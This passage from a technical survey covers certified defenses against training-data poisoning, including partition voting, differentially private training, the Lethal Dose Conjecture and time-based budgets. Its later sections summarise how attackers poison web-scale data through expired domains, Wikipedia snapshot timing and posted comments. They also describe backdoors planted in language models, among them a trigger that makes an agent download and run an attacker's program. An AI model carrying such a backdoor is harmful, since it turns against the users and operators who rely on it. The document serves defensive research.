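They claim higher certified accuracy than the earlier Rényi analysis of DP-SGD, but they don't claim to beat DPA. The formulas help explain why the comparison is close. The next table gives the radius each method certifies for the same split of the vote between two classes. It uses 100 partitions for DPA, with ties broken in the winner's favor, and the Gaussian approximation for the CIFAR-10 run.

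| Share of the winning class | DPA, 100 partitions | DP-SGD, 8 epochs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 30 | 17 |
| 90% | 40 | 26 |
| 95% | 45 | 34 |
| 99% | 49 | 48 |

For the same vote, DPA certifies more in every row. DP-SGD can certify more only if its models agree more often, which is possible because each of them trains on all 50,000 images. Stronger noise or fewer epochs would raise its radii, but the models would be weaker and agree less. With 100 partitions, DPA can never certify more than 50 changes, while DP-SGD has no such limit.

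In practice, the number of trained models limits how many insertions DP-SGD can certify, because the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample of private training runs, as in bagging. If 100 models all agree on a test input, the defender can certify about 31 insertions for that input with 99.9% confidence. This rises to about 51 insertions if 1,000 models all agree, and about 67 if 10,000 do.

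These models take a lot of computation to train. The researchers averaged each image's gradient over 50 altered copies of the image so that noise would reduce accuracy less. One private model therefore processes 8 × 50 × 50,000 = 20 million images during training. The DPA ensemble of 100 models processes at most the same number in total, since each model makes up to 400 passes over its 500 images. One thousand private models would process at least a thousand times as many images as the whole DPA ensemble. The researchers point out that defenders can train the models in parallel and ahead of time.

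DP-SGD has an advantage when the attacker can also alter the test input, as in a backdoor attack. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input as well, and the privacy profiles of training and prediction combine. In the Gaussian approximation for DP-SGD, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts from the insertions and the input change. Suppose the attacker can move the input by one standard deviation of the input noise. A 90-to-10 vote tolerates a total shift of 1.2816, so the insertions can contribute at most √(1.2816² − 1²) = 0.80, and the radius falls from 26 to 16. Under the paper's formula for combining DPA with input noise, DPA's radius for the same vote falls from 40 to 13.

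### Attacks do less than the proofs allow

In experiments, private training usually appears to protect against attacks more than these certificates prove. According to Xie and colleagues, Hong and colleagues showed in 2020 that unmodified DP-SGD can defend against poisoning. Naseri and colleagues later found that private training weakens backdoor attacks in federated learning, whether the guarantee covers whole users or single examples.

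Xie and colleagues ran five types of attack on federated models, including backdoors, flipped labels and attacks that optimise the malicious update directly. They compared the attacker's measured cost with its proven lower bound, and the two were generally close when there were few malicious users or the attack was strong. A gap in other experiments may therefore come from a weak attack as well as a loose bound. The federated attacker is also unusually powerful, since a malicious user can send the server any update, while someone who inserts an image can only influence the gradient the network computes from it.

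The certificate for inserted examples is based on a worst case that is far from normal training. Ganesh gives a case that meets the bound exactly. The model has one parameter, every clean example has a gradient of zero, every inserted example has a gradient of −1 however the model changes, and the observer sees the parameter after every step.

An attacker against a real network faces several obstacles that this example lacks:

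- Clean examples have gradients too. If the inserted examples pull the network away from the clean data, the clean gradients grow and pull it back.
- An inserted example loses force once the network has learned it, because its gradient shrinks, often to well below the clipping norm.
- The gradients of different inserted examples rarely point in exactly the same direction, and the best direction changes as the network changes.
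- The prediction depends only on the final network. The accounting also protects everything that the intermediate networks would reveal, such as traces of an early push that later training erased.

If the inserted gradients averaged a tenth of the clipping norm and everything else stayed the same, the radius in the worked run would be about 268 instead of 26. But the defender can't assume this in the certificate, because an attacker may find examples whose gradients stay large. Lowering the clipping norm doesn't help, because DP-SGD then shrinks the noise in proportion.

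The certificate also uses only the fact that 90% of the training runs predict the top class, so it must hold even if these are exactly the runs whose answers the attacker can change most easily. In a real network, the direction in which inserted examples can push most strongly may have little to do with the label of the chosen test input.

Resistance to the attacks tried so far is weaker evidence than a proof. Xie and colleagues note that newer attacks designed with the defense in mind have broken several federated defenses that had only experimental support. In the worked run, the defender can rely on protection against about 26 insertions at a 90-to-10 vote. Whether the model withstands more than that depends on the strength of future attacks.

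## How much accuracy do these defenses cost?

A defense that stops a few inserted examples from changing a model also stops the model from learning much from a few genuine ones, so accuracy falls even without an attack. The loss can be about 3 percentage points on handwritten digits and more than 20 on small photographs. The loss is much smaller if the defender starts from a network someone else has trained on other data, but the proof then depends on that data being clean.

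### More partitions, weaker models

A larger radius requires more partitions, so each base model learns from fewer examples. The table gives the results Levine and Feizi published with the method. GTSRB is the traffic-sign dataset.

| Data set | k | Images per model | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
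| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Ordinary networks trained on all of MNIST have exceeded 99% accuracy since the 1990s, so DPA is about 3 points less accurate there with 1,200 partitions and about 6 with 3,000. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-10, where *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists 92.35% for an unprotected network, 22 points above DPA with 50 partitions and 48 points above DPA with 1,000.

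On the traffic signs, Levine and Feizi's variant for label attacks reaches 97.09% accuracy. It trains every model on all the images but only some of the labels. An ordinary model should do at least as well, so DPA loses at least 8 percentage points with 50 partitions and at least 41 with 100.

These early results come from small convolutional networks of a 2013 design, which Levine and Feizi trained from scratch. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election later raised certified accuracy by a few points, but they do little to improve accuracy on clean data because they don't give each model more training data.

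Raising k increases the median radius on MNIST and lowers it on the other two data sets. A rough calculation helps explain the difference. If the wrong votes split evenly among the wrong classes, the radius is about k/2 times the gap between the share of models that are right and the share that vote for each wrong class. For MNIST with 1,200 partitions this gives 446, close to the measured median of 448. For CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions it gives 35, but the measured median is 5.

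On CIFAR-10, then, the wrong votes can't be splitting evenly on a typical image. Weak models probably make the same mistakes, such as calling a cat a dog, so one wrong class collects many of the votes. A base model's accuracy also varies widely between images. A model that is right 35% of the time may be right on nearly all the easy images and almost none of the hard ones, where adding more voters doesn't help.

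The best number of partitions, k, depends on how many insertions the defender wants to withstand. On CIFAR-10, 50 partitions certify more images against a few insertions than larger ensembles do, but only larger ensembles can certify any image against more than 25.

### ImageNet with smaller base models

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger data set, the 1,281,167 training photographs of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They also made the base models narrower. Most of the computation in a deep network grows with the square of its width, the number of channels in each layer, so k models with their width divided by √k should together take about as much computation as one full-width model.

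The ordinary model was a ResNet-50 with twice the standard width. With 16 partitions, each base model had a quarter of that width. In the table, top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the true class is among the model's five best guesses, and top-100 accuracy is the share for which it is among the 100 best, out of 1,000 classes. The last column is the time to classify all 50,000 validation images on one graphics processor.

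| k | Largest possible radius | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-100 | Total training time | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 52.53% | 76.57% | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 1 | 35.92% | 60.40% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s |
| 4 | 2 | 32.06% | 56.45% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s |
| 7 | 3 | 25.96% | 49.20% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s |
| 9 | 4 | 23.57% | 45.62% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s |
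| 16 | 8 | 18.29% | 38.11% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s |

Voting over three partitions can certify against at most one insertion among more than a million images, and it lowers top-1 accuracy by almost 17 points. Little of this loss comes from using narrower models, since a ResNet-50 of half the width scored 50.72% when trained on all the data, less than 2 points below the wide one. Most of the loss must come from giving each model a third of the data. The short training schedule may add to it, since Wang and Feizi trained for only 20 passes through the data, and a model with a third of the images makes a third as many updates in 20 passes.

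Wang and Feizi treat classification with different numbers of allowed guesses as tasks of different difficulty. With 16 partitions, top-1 accuracy falls by 34 percentage points, but top-100 accuracy falls by only 14. Partition voting is therefore more practical for coarse distinctions than for telling a thousand similar categories apart.

### Choosing k from the amount of data a model needs

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable k before training the whole ensemble. The defender finds how many examples a single model needs to come close to the target accuracy, then divides the training set size by that number. They call the result the data-to-complexity ratio. If a model needs 2,000 images and the defender has 50,000, the ratio is 25, so the defender can use about 25 partitions and certify at most 12 changes.

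The estimate takes little compute because it needs only a few small models. On ImageNet, one base model for k = 16 trains in 0.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the full ensemble.

The ratio assumes that the vote is about as accurate as one of its members, which was roughly true on ImageNet. A model trained on a third of the data scored 32.88%, and the vote of three such models scored 35.92%. With 16 partitions, a single model scored 10.93% and the vote scored 18.29%.

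Wang and Feizi describe the accuracy of the base models as a pessimistic guide to the accuracy of the vote, and on easier tasks it can be far too pessimistic. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, voting raised accuracy from 49.54% to 93.36%. A defender who required 90% accuracy from each base model would have rejected a setting that certifies half the test images against 509 changes. Voting helps most when there are many models and their mistakes differ, so defenders should also test the vote itself when possible.

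### When partitions leave almost nothing to learn from

Partition voting can lose much of its accuracy when the training set is small. Gosch and colleagues tested it on the Cora-ML citation network, which has 2,810 documents, using labels for 843 of them. An ordinary graph network, which classifies a document by combining its own features with those of the documents it is linked to, gets 78.77% right. With the labels split into 80 partitions, each model had about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote was only about 40% accurate. With 100 partitions, it was just over 20% accurate.

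Splitting the links between documents causes a different failure. Beyond about 50 partitions, hardly any links remain in each part, so the models have almost nothing to combine. Beyond about 30, the vote is less accurate than a plain network that uses only each document's own features and gets 74.02%. Changing links can't affect that plain network, so a certificate against changed links is useful only if the certified accuracy is higher than the plain network's.

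Gosch and colleagues address this by having each base model produce extra training data from its own share. For split labels, the method has three steps.

1. Spread the partition's labels along the links to neighboring documents, and keep the 50 most confident new labels for each class.
2. Train a graph network on the enlarged set, use it to label more documents, and again keep its 50 most confident labels for each class.
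3. Train the final base model on all the labels collected so far.

When the links are split into parts, a network trained on each part adds links between documents it confidently places in the same class. With these added links, accuracy on clean data returned to roughly 70% to 80%, and the certificates became much stronger.

The proof still holds because each model derives its extra labels only from its own partition and from data the attacker cannot change. An attacker who flips one label can mislead only the one model that learns from it, however many further labels that model produces.

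The method relies on linked documents usually belonging to the same class, and adding links takes a lot of computing resources on large graphs. More importantly for insertions, the certificate covers changed labels and links, but not new documents. When the labels are split, for example, every model still uses all the documents and links, so an inserted document could influence the whole vote.

### Private training without outside data

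Differentially private training trains each model on all the data, but clipping and noise make the data harder to learn from. In 2022, De, Berrada and colleagues considerably narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary training by using larger networks, larger batches and several altered copies of each image (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*). *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* lists their best CIFAR-10 accuracy without outside data as 56.4% at ε = 1 and 81.4% at the largest ε in its comparison.

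ImageNet is much harder to learn privately from scratch. At ε = 8, the method of De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) raised this to 38.1% in *DP-MicroAdam*, using an optimizer that applies only about the largest 1% of the noisy gradient's coordinates at each step and saves the rest for later. They cite 39.2% as the best result, which another group achieved in 2023 with larger networks and much more tuning.

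These values of ε are too large for useful certificates. Even at ε = 1, a 90-to-10 vote certifies only about 4 insertions. Partition voting is therefore the better defense on CIFAR-10 without outside data. DPA with 50 partitions is 70.16% accurate and certifies half of all test images against 9 changes, while a private model at ε = 1 is 56.4% accurate. A vote over many private models would probably be more accurate than one model, but it is unlikely to gain 14 points and also certify half the images against 9 changes.

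*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* also reports 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 for its own method, but that method protects only the training images, not their labels. An inserted example includes a label, so this result does not provide a certificate against insertions.

### What pretrained features recover

A network that starts from random weights has to use the same examples to learn both how to describe an image and which descriptions belong to which class. A pretrained network already provides the descriptions, usually called features. The base model then only has to learn which features belong to which class, often with a single layer of weights, and a few examples per class are enough for that.

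Levine and Feizi's variant for label attacks is much more accurate on CIFAR-10 when its models use features learned from all the unlabelled training images. With 1,000 partitions, each model is trained on the labels of only 50 images. A model trained from scratch is 23.20% accurate, and the vote is 44.52% accurate. With the learned features, these figures rise to 75.83% and 89.02%, and the median radius is 392 label changes. On MNIST, the features raise the accuracy of the vote over 3,000 models only from 93.36% to 93.90%.

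Pretraining also helps private training. Starting from good weights reduces the number of noisy steps needed, and training only the last layers leaves fewer weights to add noise to. Hudişteanu and colleagues took image networks that others had trained on ImageNet without privacy and trained them further with differential privacy at ε = 8. The largest reached 97.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.53% for the same network without privacy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 83.63% and 90.53%.

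These results also use an ε that certifies almost nothing. De and colleagues have a more relevant figure of 83.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.5, reached with a large amount of additional pretraining data. By the Gaussian approximation, that setting would certify about 10 insertions at a 90-to-10 vote. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) generates private synthetic features from a pretrained network's output, trains a simple two-layer network on them, and claims a new best result for private training on CIFAR-10.

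### The proof then assumes clean pretraining

All the base models share the pretrained network, so an attacker who tampers with it can influence every vote. With pretrained features, a certificate from partition voting or private training therefore means only that the prediction stays the same after r insertions into the defender's own training set, provided the attacker has not touched the pretraining data.

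Papers on private training can make this assumption look safer than it is, because they call the pretraining data "public". *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) defines public data as data free of any privacy constraint. That is enough for a privacy guarantee, since revealing a public photograph harms nobody. Protection against poisoning depends instead on who could have added to the data, and nearly anyone with a website could have added to a large collection of internet images. One of the standard settings the paper recommends uses a model pretrained on such a collection, LAION-2B.

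A defender could try to extend the certificate to the pretraining data by splitting it too and training a separate feature network on each partition. But each network would then learn from only a small part of the data, which is the problem pretraining was meant to solve. A simpler option is to choose a pretraining set that an attacker had little opportunity to change, such as one the defender collected or checked. The defender would then be relying on a judgement about the data's history, which no theorem supports.

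Pretrained features may also help less outside the usual benchmarks, including when certified defenses are built on them. Mokhtari and colleagues note that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are both mostly photographs of everyday objects, while medical images look different and may be rare in public collections. They therefore propose testing private training on 224,316 chest X-rays and on a set of retina photographs with 35,126 training images.

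They also recommend comparing private models with "zero-shot" classification, in which a large pretrained model labels images without using any examples from the training set. This corresponds to ε = 0, and insertions can't affect it. Like the plain network that ignored the links in Cora-ML, it serves as a baseline, and a defender gains nothing from a certified model that is less accurate.

### Rare classes

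The accuracies above are averages over whole test sets, so they can hide much larger losses on classes with few examples. If a certificate covers deletions, the size of a class also limits its certified radius. Suppose a class has 20 training examples and the learner never predicts a class it hasn't seen. Deleting those 20 examples would change every correct prediction of that class, so no defense can give such a prediction a radius of 20 or more.

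With DPA the problem begins earlier, when the defender partitions the data. Hashing those 20 examples into 50 partitions leaves about two thirds of the partitions with none of them. Only about 17 of the 50 models can then vote for the class, so it can win only if the other votes are split among many classes.

Private training has the same difficulty. In the CIFAR-10 run from the previous section, 20 examples can shift the result by at most 0.95 standard deviations. If a model trained without them gives some image the rare label 1% of the time, a model trained with them gives it that label at most 8.5% of the time. The noise limits the effect of genuine examples as well as inserted ones, so it also prevents the model from learning a true pattern from only 20 genuine examples.

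The size of these losses depends on the data. In the traffic-sign results, accuracy fell from 89.20% to 55.90% when the number of images per model halved, from about 18 to about 9 per class. The models may have had too few examples of some signs, but an average over all 43 classes isn't enough to confirm this.

### The cost in computation

Training a partition ensemble takes less compute than the number of models suggests, because each model trains on little data. Based on Levine and Feizi's training times, 50 models on CIFAR-10 take about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and 1,000 models take about 5 hours. The total rises with the number of models because each has some fixed overhead. The 3,000 MNIST models take about 13.5 hours, although the defender can train them in parallel.

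On ImageNet, the ensembles of narrow models trained faster than the ordinary model but predicted more slowly, because every model has to process every input. With 16 partitions, prediction took 5.7 times as long. Each of the 16 models had a quarter of the ordinary model's width and should have run 16 times as fast, but ran only about 3 times as fast. Wang and Feizi attribute this to the final layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes and shrinks in proportion to the width rather than its square. They expect larger speedups on tasks with fewer classes.

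Pretrained features can remove most of this computation. If each of the k base models is a single small layer on top of the same frozen network, the defender runs that network once per input and then applies the k layers to its output.

Private training from scratch takes far more compute. Hudişteanu and colleagues trained one private ImageNet model in 8.5 days on eight H100 processors, and the earlier 32.4% result took four days on 32 of them. Training 1,000 models like the first for a vote would take 68,000 processor-days, and each prediction would require running all 1,000.

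## How do certified budgets compare with what an attacker can insert?

A certified radius is a number of examples, so how useful it is depends on the size of the training set and on how many examples an outsider can add. Dividing the median certified radius by the size of the training set gives a share that is easier to compare between tasks. The table shows this share for partition voting (DPA), using Levine and Feizi's published radii.

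| Data set | Training images | Images per model | Median radius | Share of the training set | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 3,000 | 60,000 | 20 | 509 | 0.85% | 2.5% |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 39,200 | 784 | 20 | 0.051% | 0.064% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.018% | 0.05% |

The last column follows from the limit of k/2 on any radius. Each model trains on n/k images, so k/2 insertions, as a share of the n training images, equal 1 divided by twice the number of images per model. For a given number of images per model, this share is the same whatever the size of the training set.

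On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the median radius is about a third of the largest possible one. As a share of the training set, it is 47 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, almost entirely because each CIFAR-10 model trains on 50 times as many images. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary far more than handwritten digits, so a model needs many more of them. On ImageNet, with 16 partitions, each model trains on about 80,000 photographs, and the largest possible radius is 8 of the 1.28 million images, or 0.0006%.

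### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that the amount of data a task requires limits every defense, including those that don't use voting. For a given test input, let m be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with at least a chosen probability. According to the conjecture, if the training set has n examples, an attacker needs on average at most a constant times n/m insertions and deletions to reduce any learner's chance of getting that input right to that of a random guess among the classes.

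The attacker knows the distribution the clean data is drawn from. The conjecture covers only learners that use their data, since poisoning cannot affect a learner that always gives the same answer.

Intuitively, if n/m of the examples are poisoned, a random group of m examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the defender can't count on any group being both clean and large enough to learn from.

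Each value of m applies to a single test input. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognise than a 6, 8 or 9, so they expect the number of poisoned examples a defense can tolerate to vary by digit too.

### Fifty partitions of a thousand images

Suppose the best learner needs m = 1,000 images to classify a test photograph correctly, and the defender has n = 50,000. Splitting the data into n/m = 50 partitions gives each model just enough images, so no certificate can exceed 25 insertions.

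In general, DPA with parts of size m certifies about n/m times half the winner's lead in vote share. The conjectured upper limit for any defense is also proportional to n/m, so DPA would come within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that the base model is the most data-efficient learner and the lead doesn't shrink towards zero. The same argument applies to Finite Aggregation. But the conjecture doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't rule out another defense that tolerates 100 insertions in this example.

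If the conjecture is right, defenders should look for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how DPA's base models train, using stronger automatic image alterations, smaller batches and longer training. On CIFAR-10, the new base models matched the old ones with half as many images, so the defender could double k. DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many changes at similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, the new models needed only a quarter to a third of the images, and DPA tolerated more than three times as many changes.

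Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent exception. Certified nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the most similar training images, had tolerated far more poisoned examples than DPA when the required accuracy was low. They compared images using hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's base models the same features and a similar rule, DPA's results became comparable, which showed that the advantage had come from a learner that needed less data.

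### Where the conjecture holds

Wang and colleagues prove their claim for specific problems. In the first, every class has exactly one input, and the learner must match each input to its label, which takes a number of examples proportional to the number of classes. Each class makes up only a small part of the training set, and an attacker can hide a class's correct label by corrupting about as many examples as that class has.

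In the second problem, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise. With 1,000 possible inputs and 50,000 training examples, the test input appears about 50 times. An attacker who adds 50 copies with a wrong label leaves the learner with equal evidence for two answers. The learner needs about 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing the test input, so n/m is again 50,000/1,000 = 50.

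In the third problem, each class is a bell curve around an unknown center, and the correct label is the class with the nearest center. Wang and colleagues count this case as proved too, but their two results leave a possible gap. One gives a lower bound on m, and the other gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough to defeat any learner. If the true m is well above the lower bound, n/m is far smaller than the number of poisoned examples in their attack.

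DPA can certify far fewer insertions than another defender could withstand when the test input is almost equally close to two classes. Suppose two one-dimensional classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the test input is 0.01 closer to the first center than to the second. A learner that compares class averages needs about 40,000 examples to be right 84% of the time, and no learner can do much better. DPA could split 4 million examples into 100 partitions of that size, but it could certify at most 50 insertions. A defender who compares class medians over all 4 million examples would still answer correctly more than 99% of the time after 10,000 insertions, because each insertion barely moves a median.

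The conjecture therefore seems to fail here, unless its constant is allowed to vary by task. It is more convincing when a learner needs many examples to encounter something rare than when it needs them to average out noise. Learning from photographs probably involves both. Later papers that cite the conjecture, such as *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), still describe the optimality of partition voting as a consequence of the conjecture, not as an established result.

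*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves a theorem that supports the same scaling for the average over test inputs. The attacker knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training set. The true rule belongs to a class with VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The lowest error any learner can guarantee is then proportional to d × η. Learning such a class to a fixed accuracy takes a number of examples m proportional to d, so the error stays low only while η is small compared with 1/m. The theorem concerns the worst data distribution for each class, and a real task may be easier.

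### What an attacker can buy

Of the measured ways to insert data into a large training set, buying expired web domains is the cheapest. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those addresses belong to expired domains. Whoever buys such a domain controls which images later users download from it.

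"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 of its 408 million listed images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 204,000 images, and at least 0.1% of COYO-700M. Images on expired domains would be missing from a clean download, so each image the attacker controls counts as an insertion.

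These shares are close to what DPA certifies on CIFAR-10, but the comparison holds only for tasks that need equally little data. If a model needed only 1,000 images, a defender could in principle split LAION-400M into 408,000 parts and certify at most 204,000 insertions, which is the number an attacker can buy for $1,000. If a model needed 400,000 images, the limit would be about 510 insertions, and the $60 attacker could make about 80 times as many. The 400,000-image case is more realistic for a task like ImageNet, where a model trained on 427,000 images reached only 33% accuracy.

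A buyer controls the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still works. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose existing captions suited the attack. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of tests. In another test, the attack made an image filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

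Many developers train on Wikipedia's regular snapshots. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before its turn, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator removes it minutes later. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate ignores limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts, which would probably keep the total far lower.

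Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the image collections, and found none. After they contacted the maintainers, those of six data sets published a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets a downloader reject any image that has changed. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, and only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one older collection matched their original hashes.

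### A number of documents instead of a share

Researchers usually assumed that a poisoning attack needs a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

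Inserting 250 documents taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

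More recent experiments show that some backdoors do survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a particular company name. With 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of the data, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for a model about a seventh of its size.

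Some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the volume that Souly and colleagues used. But a second trigger, made of rare punctuation marks, had a success rate of only 10.5% even when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and the trigger, and 250 documents isn't a universal threshold.

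*SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher threshold for a hidden tool-use behaviour planted during fine-tuning. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and near the threshold the outcome depended on the random seed.

To deliver 250 documents, an attacker could post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set, by simulating the process on pages from a public web crawl:

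- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments. This assumes the sites accept automated posts.

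Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest models kept about 40% of this bias and the larger ones less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for their triggered behaviour.

### Does more clean data help?

A count-based attack becomes easier to hide as the training set grows, because the same 250 documents are a smaller share of it. The experiments suggest that the extra clean data gives an ordinary model little protection. It does help a partition ensemble, because doubling the training set allows twice as many partitions and doubles the largest certified radius, provided the amount of data each model needs stays the same. A fixed number of inserted documents therefore becomes a smaller fraction of that radius as the defender collects more data.

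If an attacker's access grows with the data set, their insertions grow as fast as the certified radius. For example, someone who controls 0.01% of the web's images controls 0.01% of any large sample of them. To keep the certified radius above the number of insertions, the defender has to reduce the amount of data each model needs or limit the attacker's share.

### Copies, accounts and domains

The number of inserted examples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when each additional example takes almost no work to make. In partition voting, exact copies of an image change at most one vote, but an attacker can spread them over as many partitions as needed by altering a pixel in each copy. In bagging and differentially private training, each copy counts separately toward the budget, even an exact one.

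Removing near-duplicates before training would help, but it can invalidate the proof. If one inserted image resembles several clean ones, a filter that keeps one image from each group of near-duplicates might delete all of the clean ones. The defender would then have to count one insertion as several changes to the training set.

A defender can limit an attacker's contribution by counting sources instead of examples. In partition voting, the defender hashes the contributor's account name or the web domain, so that everything from one source goes to the same partition. The proof stays the same, with r now the number of hostile sources. Suppose the $60 attacker buys five domains that together host 40,800 images in LAION-400M. The attacker could reach every model in any ensemble of practical size if the defender hashes by image, but could change at most five votes if the defender hashes by domain.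 Hashing by domain makes the partitions less equal in size, because a few large sites supply many of the images.

Domain hashing does little against the comment attack, which spreads its text over thousands of websites that the attacker doesn't own. Account hashing fails if one person can open thousands of accounts, so a certificate for 25 accounts is useful only if accounts are hard to obtain, for example because each requires a verified identity or a payment.

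Differential privacy allows a similar choice. Xie and colleagues' guarantee for federated learning counts whole users. Ordinary DP-SGD counts examples, but the defender can cap the number accepted from each account and divide the radius by that cap. If each account may contribute at most five examples, a radius of 26 insertions covers five hostile accounts.

### Budgets measured in time

When the defender collects data continuously, an attacker can post any number of examples but can't backdate them. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi use this to certify predictions without limiting the number of poisoned examples. They measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (how long it lasted).

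The temporal aggregation defense trains one new model each period on the data from the most recent period or few periods. The latest k models vote. If the period is a month, an attack that began 8 months ago can affect only the 8 newest models, however much data it added.

Suppose 24 monthly models vote. To certify a prediction against an attack that began in the last 8 months, the defender counts only the 16 oldest models. If 12 of them vote for the winner and 4 for its closest rival, the attacker's 8 models can raise the rival to at most 12 votes, so the prediction holds if the tie-breaking rule favors the winner.

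The defender doesn't know when an attack of limited duration happened, so they have to check every possible stretch of months. If each model trains on one month of data, a six-month attack affects six models, so the other 18 must give the winner a lead of at least six votes. If each model trains on three months, the same attack affects eight models, because the two models trained just after it ended also use data from the attack period.

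Wang and Feizi tested a vote of monthly models on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of new headlines correctly. A vote of 24 monthly models was nearly as accurate. It certified a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and a sizable share against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

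The method suits services that already retrain regularly, since each update requires only one new model. It also works well where old data goes stale. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was 59.00% accurate, compared with 25.56% for one trained on the latest twelve months. But for travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.30% to 62.26%.

The guarantee depends on dates that the attacker can't forge. Wang and Feizi suggest using the upload date shown on a website or the date when the defender first saw the example. Upload dates are risky for web data because an image on a repurchased domain may carry the date when the collection first listed its address, and a new comment under an old article may carry the article's date. Either would let an attacker place new poison in an old model's training data. Using the date when the defender first downloaded the content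 avoids this, but a developer who builds a data set from one large crawl has the same date for every example.

An attacker can also get around a time limit by waiting. Someone who buys an expired domain can hold it for years at little cost, and a certificate against attacks that began within the last 11 months doesn't cover one that began two years ago. Wang and Feizi note that a defender can combine a time budget with a budget on the number of insertions. If each model trains on one period's data, one inserted example changes at most one vote, so the same ensemble also certifies against a number of insertions regardless of when they happened.

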